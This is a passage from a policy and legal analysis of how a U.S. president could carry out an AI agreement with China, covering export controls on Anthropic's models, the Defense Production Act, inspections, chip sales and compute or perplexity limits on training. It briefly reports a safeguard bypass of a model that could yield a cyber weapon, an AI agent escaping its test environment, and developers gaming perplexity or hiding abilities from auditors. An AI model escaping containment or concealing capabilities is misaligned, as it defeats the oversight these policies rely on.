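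The two sides disagree about why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the explanation from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic answered that the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

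The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. In his letter, he mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both models. It had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

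On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but they did not publish it.

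### The legal basis for the June controls

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

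Neither the regulation nor the statutory provision fits the letter well. The regulation covers named countries, but the letter applied equally to, for example, a Canadian accountant. The provision covers technology that several agencies have jointly identified. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic controls and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with the provision unless an earlier review had already covered such models.

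A more basic problem is whether using a model is an export at all. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a rival can collect enough answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The regulations still do not count showing a foreigner the running version as a deemed export. The House also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. This is weak evidence, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt.

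Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's position was at least plausible. He distinguished three things officials might control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the model. The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would affect almost no one in the public, because the weights never leave the company's computers. Controlling dangerous answers is arguably lawful too, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. To justify blocking all use by foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

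In Loveless (2026), *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out a simpler defence of what the government did: officials who fear a leak of dangerous technology should stop it first and settle the technical arguments later. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it does not explain why the controls had to cover people in friendly countries. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the shutdown also hurt the defenders who were using the models to protect their networks.

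Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. The controls showed that a legally doubtful power can work for 18 days when a company complies at once, but an agreement with China would have to survive years of lawsuits from developers and their customers.

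### Whether the government already licenses AI models

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the liberal Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what tests a model must pass, who gets it first and when the public can have it. He says no single measure amounts to licensing, but together they do. In his view, other developers can't treat the government's requests as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He also warns that because the framework is secret, an administration could give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street, raises a similar worry about whether the government has a "kill-switch for American AI labs" whenever someone finds a flaw.

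The administration responds that the arrangement is voluntary and that the president expressly ruled out licensing. Sacks says the June controls were a last resort against one company that had refused to fix a serious danger, and that officials removed them once it cooperated.

Legally, the administration has the better argument, because no federal licensing rule requires a developer that has received no letter to get permission before releasing a model. In practice, Conner is closer to the truth about releases, since two of the three leading American developers changed their releases within a month because of the government. But the system is less orderly than "licensing" suggests. A licensing agency normally publishes its criteria and applies them to everyone, whereas the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

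The disorder matters to a foreign government because Chinese negotiators could not point to any published rule that an American company has to follow, and would have little reason to think the next president would use the same pressure for the same purpose. The argument is also only about releases, while clause 4 limits what companies build.

### Stopping a training run

A developer can spend months training a model before it has anything to release. If the computers are in Texas and the staff are American, nothing crosses a border and nobody shows technology to a foreigner, so export controls don't apply to the training. A ban on release would make an expensive training run less attractive, but the developer could still use the finished model internally, including to help design the next one.

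Export controls have one indirect use here, which is to slow a training run. If officials required a licence before foreign nationals could handle a model's weights, employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would have to stop working on it. The delay could be severe at a company with many foreign researchers, though the company could continue with its American staff. As Rozenshtein points out, the requirement could also remove some of the people who know how to make the model safe.

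The Defense Production Act of 1950 might work more directly, because it covers what companies do inside the United States. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use these powers to limit training. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met certain conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model.

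Both would stretch the act a long way. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. AI chips may well be scarce, but a finding that would justify sending them to the Pentagon would not obviously justify leaving them idle because a president had promised China a slowdown.

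Two other parts of the act are more useful. One of them, Section 705, lets the government demand information from companies. Biden's 2023 order relied on the act to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests, and by January 2024 the Commerce Department was requiring these reports. Critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction, but the Institute for Law & AI considered this argument weak. Trump later revoked the order, but a president could probably require similar reports again. A president could therefore more easily promise China information about training runs than a limit on them.

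Section 708 covers voluntary agreements between companies. Competitors who agreed to slow down together could normally face an antitrust case, because the agreement might delay better products. The section gives companies a defence against such a case if they follow an agreement the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use section 708 to pause, or to set an agreed pace for larger training runs. This is the closest existing law comes to clause 4, although any developer could refuse to join.

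Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The current extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), became law in September as part of a stopgap spending bill, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The power to approve voluntary agreements is one of the few provisions that do not expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to extend the expiring provisions until 2031, but its bill would allow the president to use the Title I power over contracts only in a declared emergency or disaster.

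### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad can block or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Most American sanctions rest on this act. A president could use it to stop a company from serving Chinese customers, but it is harder to apply to a purely American training run, which has no foreign buyer. Government lawyers might argue that a developer's foreign investors give the president authority over what it does with its own computers, but that would be an ambitious use of the act.

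The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* made it riskier for presidents to rely on broad readings of the act. Trump had used the act to put tariffs on goods from almost every country, and Learning Resources, an educational toy company, sued. The justices held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, added that a president who claims a power of great economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, even in an emergency or in foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

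The ruling does not directly protect AI developers, because the case centered on Congress's constitutional power to tax, and the act still lets a president block transactions outright. But a cap on American training runs, like the policy in that case, would have enormous economic consequences and depend on general words in an old statute. A developer's lawyers would therefore rely on the case in their complaint, and they would make the same argument about the word "allocate" in the Defense Production Act.

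The 1977 act also bars controls on "informational materials", such as films, publications and artworks. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, partly for this reason. A model's answers might also count as informational materials. Harvard Law Review concludes that the act would have been an even weaker basis for the Anthropic controls than the export rules were.

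### Procurement terms

As a customer, the government can also require safety tests for the models it buys, limit how a supplier's staff handle them, or switch suppliers. In 2025, Trump ordered agencies to avoid buying what he called "woke AI". In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court.

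A term in a federal contract binds only companies that want the contract, and it must relate to the purchase. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a statute about economical and efficient purchasing. Several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority under that statute. A clause that barred a supplier from training any large model, for any customer, would face the same objection.

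### Free speech and property

American courts distrust laws that require permission before publication more than any other kind of restriction. In the 1990s, export rules required a mathematician named Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech. It then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Courts have not settled whether the same applies to a model's weights, which no human can read, or to its answers. A company that wanted to publish its weights would at least have a serious argument that requiring permission violates its freedom of speech.

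A limit on training is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than an order delaying a release. If officials set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations, it doesn't depend on what the model will say or on anyone's opinions. Judges would probably ask whether the government had an important reason and had restricted no more speech than it needed to. But a president acting alone has hardly any statute to base a training limit on, while delaying a release has more statutory support.

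A Supreme Court precedent weakens the objection based on property. In 1942, the federal War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to metals more useful for the war. The owners sought compensation, but in 1958 the Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. A developer under clause 4 would lose less than the mine owners did, since it could keep running its data centres and selling its existing models. But the Board acted in wartime under powers from Congress, so the case helps a president only after Congress has legislated.

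### Clause 4

Under existing law, a president could not honestly promise China that no American company would build a model above an agreed limit. The president could instead promise to collect reports on large training runs, bring developers together under section 708, and press them to delay releases. If the developers wanted a limit anyway, as some of their leaders say they do, these measures might be enough for a year or two. But a single large developer that declined to join could lawfully exceed the limit, and the president would have no reliable way to stop it unless Congress passed one of the frontier AI laws it is now discussing.

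### Inspectors and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled for the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm against workplace safety inspectors who had arrived without a warrant. It held that inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses entry, though they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they chose the business under a neutral plan. There is an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, but in 2015 the Court noted that it had recognised only four (liquor, firearms, mining and scrapyards for cars), and data centres are not among them.

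The warrant rules in the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention follow this pattern. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, American officials must submit a sworn statement showing that the convention covers the site, what the inspectors will examine, and either that the site was chosen under neutral criteria or that there is specific evidence against it. If they show this, the judge must issue the warrant. An owner who still refuses faces a fine for each day of delay. The statute also lets a company sue the United States, rather than the inspectors' organisation, if an inspector takes its property, which can include trade secrets.

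If Congress wrote similar rules for data centres, compensation would probably not be an obstacle. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers regular access to it, but the majority added that ordinary health and safety inspections generally aren't takings.

Without a new statute, clause 5 fails almost completely. The convention's implementing law covers chemicals, and no other law gives Chinese officials a right to enter an American building. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets American officials inspect a company's premises if the inspection is necessary to carry out that act. They could perhaps visit a data centre and tell Beijing what they found. But if the company asked for confidentiality, the president could disclose the information only after determining that withholding it would harm the national defence, which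 would be hard to justify for trade secrets going to China.

A president could still arrange visits to companies that agreed to them. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector would count as an export, so the Commerce Department would have to issue a licence. Issuing that licence is one of the few steps in clause 5 that the executive can take by itself.

### Chip sales and clause 3

The president has more power to carry out clause 3 than the other two clauses, because chips sold to China are exports. The law allows the president much discretion over them, as the past two years show. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just within earlier American limits, but it reversed the ban a few months later. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. A rule in January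 2026 replaced a presumption against H200 licences with case-by-case review, limited sales to China to half of the chip's sales in the United States, and required exporters to certify that their customers would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Even that limit could allow sales of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026).

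Sacks defended the change by arguing that China would otherwise build its own chip industry, while Chinese companies' dependence on American chips gives Washington some leverage. Critics answered that nobody could check the certifications once the chips were inside China. The reversals matter more for an agreement than who was right, because they show that a president can allow chip sales to China within weeks and stop them just as quickly. The Chinese government appears to have understood this, because it told its companies to hold off buying the H20 and later the H200.

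Many members of Congress disliked the policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, passed that committee by 42 votes to 2 in January. That version divided AI chips into two groups. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models, the department would have to refuse every licence. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

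The first of these restrictions is weak because a president could veto the resolution, as with the Iran review law. Mast's committee took the idea from the rules on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions since the 1970s without blocking a sale. Khawam argues that such rules still help, because officials consult Congress beforehand and sometimes hold back a sale that a senior member opposes. The ban on the best chips is much stronger because a president could not waive it.

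When someone on social media called the bill an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." This is not a very convincing constitutional objection, because the president controls chip exports only under powers that Congress delegated. Congress took back some of those powers in 1998, when it tightened the rules on exporting commercial satellites after a controversy over technology reaching China.

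In July, members moved to attach the bill and two others, on chipmaking equipment and chip security, to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 10 November they were still only candidates for inclusion (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties criticised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's compliance with export rules. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that this criticism pushed lawmakers to back the package.

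The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It includes language from all three chip bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Attaching the measures to this bill makes a veto harder, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and overrode Trump when he vetoed one in December 2020.

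The package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but let the government keep approving H200 sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If it becomes law on those terms, a president could still use clause 3 to offer Xi more H200s or easier licences for them, but could no longer offer the Blackwell-class chips that China would value most.

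## Domestic AI regulation in the negotiations

The chip package would reduce what a president can offer Xi in negotiations, but a law on frontier models could add to it by letting the president promise limits that no official can currently enforce.

Domestic regulation can play three roles in a negotiation between states. A government can use it to keep a promise, as when a statute lets officials stop a company from breaking clause 4. A government can also offer to tighten, loosen or delay a rule in return for something else. Finally, regulation can be the subject of the negotiation, when governments try to agree on what each other's rules should contain.

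American chip rules already serve as leverage in negotiations with China, though not very reliable leverage. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each by the time of the May summit. American rules also required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. The article argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. A Chinese university has reason to emphasise China's grievances, but Nvidia had indeed not delivered any of the approved chips when the article came out.

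Treasury Secretary Bessent has described regulation as a subject of negotiation. According to Fudan University, he said that the United States would build its own values and preferred practices into AI models and then spread them to other countries. Xi also wants rules that cross borders, but he wants governments to write them together. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July.

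Trump rejected that idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of robust regulation", he told the other leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). But he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Xi called for coordination and human control when he met Trump that day.

The two positions may be closer than they sound. EconoTimes describes Trump as opposing global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and a deal between two countries need not do either. In May he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". But "any form" of robust regulation, taken literally, includes clause 4 and the statute it needs. Xi's remarks don't commit him to clause 4 either, because a government can favour human control without accepting a limit on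 what its companies build.

### Whether domestic rules have to come first

The case for legislating first is that an American president cannot yet make every developer obey a limit. Chinese negotiators would know this from American law, so they would concede little in exchange for a promise that depends on a future vote in Congress. If Congress had already passed the statute, the president could offer limits that the government had the power to enforce. Regulators would also have learned which limits they can check before diplomats wrote one into an agreement.

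Domestic regulation largely came before international limits in the protection of the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate substances that threatened the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone. When countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the agency could write the protocol's limits into American regulations the next year without waiting for a new statute. American producers had come to support international limits by then, partly because they expected more rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too.

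The opposing argument is that a country that limits itself first has nothing left to trade. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. An American limit on AI could also let Chinese developers catch up. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". On that view, a law that shrinks the lead also weakens the American negotiating position.

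Senators have backed this argument before. In 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries, including China.

The objection is strong against an unconditional cap on frontier models but much weaker against rules on testing, reporting and outside evaluators. Those rules take developers some time, but they would be useful even if China did nothing, and officials would need them to run a cap later.

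For the cap itself, Congress could avoid the choice by passing a conditional law. The law would limit American developers only once the president certified that China had put an equivalent limit in force, and the American limit would lapse if China abandoned its own. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable arrangement in *Field v. Clark* (1892), a case about a law that let the president end duty-free entry for sugar and other goods from countries that treated American products unfairly. A conditional law would give the president the power to keep the promise without limiting American developers before China limited its own. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress would have to specify what counts as proof of Chinese compliance, because a president could otherwise certify it on weak evidence.

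### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published the most prominent plan that combines American legislation and talks with China. In September he proposed that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He presented these as three steps, with China last, but did not say that each must be complete before the next begins.

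*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

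Amodei therefore accepts the worry about losing a lead, but would protect the lead with chip controls instead of leaving American developers unregulated. This is coherent as domestic policy but harder as diplomacy, because it removes clause 3, the concession most likely to be offered in return for clause 4. Without that concession, China would have to accept the limit for its own safety or to slow the American companies.

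The plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would serve its own interests. Audits and evaluators do cost a small developer relatively more than they cost Anthropic. But speed limits would mostly restrict the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and Sacks's charge leaves open how a president could keep a promise to China without a statute.

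Safety advocates had criticised Anthropic for the opposite reason a month earlier. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Critics called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

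The provision on blocking models was the most important one for an agreement with China. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer exceeded the limit in clause 4 with a model that seemed harmless, the United States would be in breach, but the government would lose in court because exceeding the limit doesn't prove an imminent catastrophic risk. A law written to carry out clause 4 would have to make exceeding the limit an offence in itself.

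A law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill but could face resistance from the White House. Trump could veto the bill. Unless Congress overrode him, he would have to sign the kind of regulation he opposed at APEC before he could credibly offer Xi clause 4.

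### China's own AI rules

China has regulated public AI services more closely than the United States has. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

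The assessment mainly covers content. Under a national standard in effect since November 2025, developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. The listed risks include threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Other rules require labels on AI-generated material. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no maximum size for a model.

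Under these rules, China could limit releases more easily than training. Chinese officials already know the main developers and can delay a public launch, a power that American law does not provide. But the 2023 measures exempt research and development not offered to the public, so a developer could train a very large model and use it internally without registering it. Chinese ministries could close that gap by amending their own measures, which is much faster than passing a statute through Congress. They could reopen it just as quickly, and the published register would not help American officials notice, because it lists services and companies but not the computing power behind them.

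### Counting training operations

A limit on frontier models needs a threshold that both governments can measure. Most existing rules set theirs by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier developers applies above 10²⁶.

Inspectors can estimate the computation used in a training run by counting the chips and checking how long they have been running, without seeing the model. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Because inspectors can make this estimate during the run, officials can object before it is finished.

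The number of operations used to train a model has become a poorer guide to what it can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, used 90 to 99 per cent of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages and from using other models to produce training data. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift was undermining an assumption about scale behind laws in several countries, including China.

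Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A limit at California's threshold would not have prevented Anthropic from training those models.

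### Perplexity

Amodei's September essay left open how to measure the pace of AI, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an answer on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposing that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

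A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

On a test text of four tokens, an older model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A newer model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/16, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the newer model has a perplexity of 2, which is better because lower perplexity means less uncertainty.

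Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. On a test made from OpenAI's own code, Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would promise not to pass a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

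Negotiators might not have long to agree on that limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the older one.

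Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for proof of safeguards before developers pass each threshold. They wrote that in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Governments have the same worry about acting first. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name a first limit, anyone to check it or a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) read the statement as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

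### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training. It does not measure the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. A cap on loss would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the argument that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

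OpenAI's models support the first objection. GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap set in 2023 at GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

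One estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compared 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect for a single rule, though companies would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

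Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game. In the four-token example, a developer could train the newer model to give one of the correct tokens a probability of one in a million. This would raise its perplexity from 2 to about 53, though it might be just as capable at everything a customer or an army cares about. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. They think auditors would catch crude tricks like this, but only by examining the training methods and data and trying to draw out abilities the company had hidden.

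Honest developers would need a common measure too. If another company's software cuts the same text into eight tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability of 1/16, the perplexity is only 1.41. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Testers can easily correct for this by dividing by the text's length in characters instead of tokens. A more basic problem is that perplexity also depends on a model's confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity.

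Even so, Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity cap with a reasonable outside referee, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could improve the standard later. They worry more about the progress that companies would make but not use. Someone could steal it, or a company that broke the cap could quickly reach the level it would have reached without one.

### What a negotiator could offer under clause 4

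The choice of measure determines what an American negotiator has to ask of companies and what Chinese inspectors have to see. If the limit is on operations, clause 4 could forbid any training run that uses more than a stated number of them. Inspectors under clause 5 would check chips, electricity and operating records, so the model itself could stay secret. The United States would need a statute that set the number and gave inspectors access to the buildings.

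To enforce a limit on perplexity, testers would have to run the raw model as it exists before reinforcement learning, which customers usually don't see. They would also need a test text that neither country's developers had trained on. OpenAI's test would not work because it uses internal code, which no American company would give to Beijing. Ivanov's approach of using text that appeared after the models' training data ended would work better, but the governments would still have to agree on how much of it should be Chinese, English or code. To detect gaming, inspectors would have to study the training methods, which are the secrets that American companies and the officials who write export controls most want to keep from China.

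A perplexity limit would measure progress in the first stage of training more directly than a limit on operations, but it would be much harder to offer to a rival. It suits an arrangement among American companies with a trusted auditor. A limit on operations is better for clause 4, provided it counts every stage of training and the governments agree beforehand to lower it as methods improve. If developers learned to build the same model with a third of the operations, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ to have the same effect. Each reduction would require a new negotiation unless the agreement included a formula or let a joint body decide.

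Perplexity could still be useful as information. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their trends, so an American president could easily suggest that the two governments exchange such figures for their leading developers. Each side would then have warning of a sudden acceleration without either having to stop, and a president could probably collect the American figures under existing reporting powers. This promise would be much smaller than clause 4, but a president could keep it before Congress acts.

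### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have tried to set rules for more than two countries. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

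The Paris Call could still help American and Chinese negotiators if its signatories work out what an incident alert should contain, because the two governments have not yet published this for their own channel. It does not help with clause 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted no limit on their models when they signed, and any limit they did accept would not bind Google.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A Secretary-General cannot impose such a framework, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to pursue it. The appeal is closer to Xi's request for shared rules than to anything Trump has supported. Four days earlier, Trump had told the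 leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

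## Who can bind China, Russia and other powers

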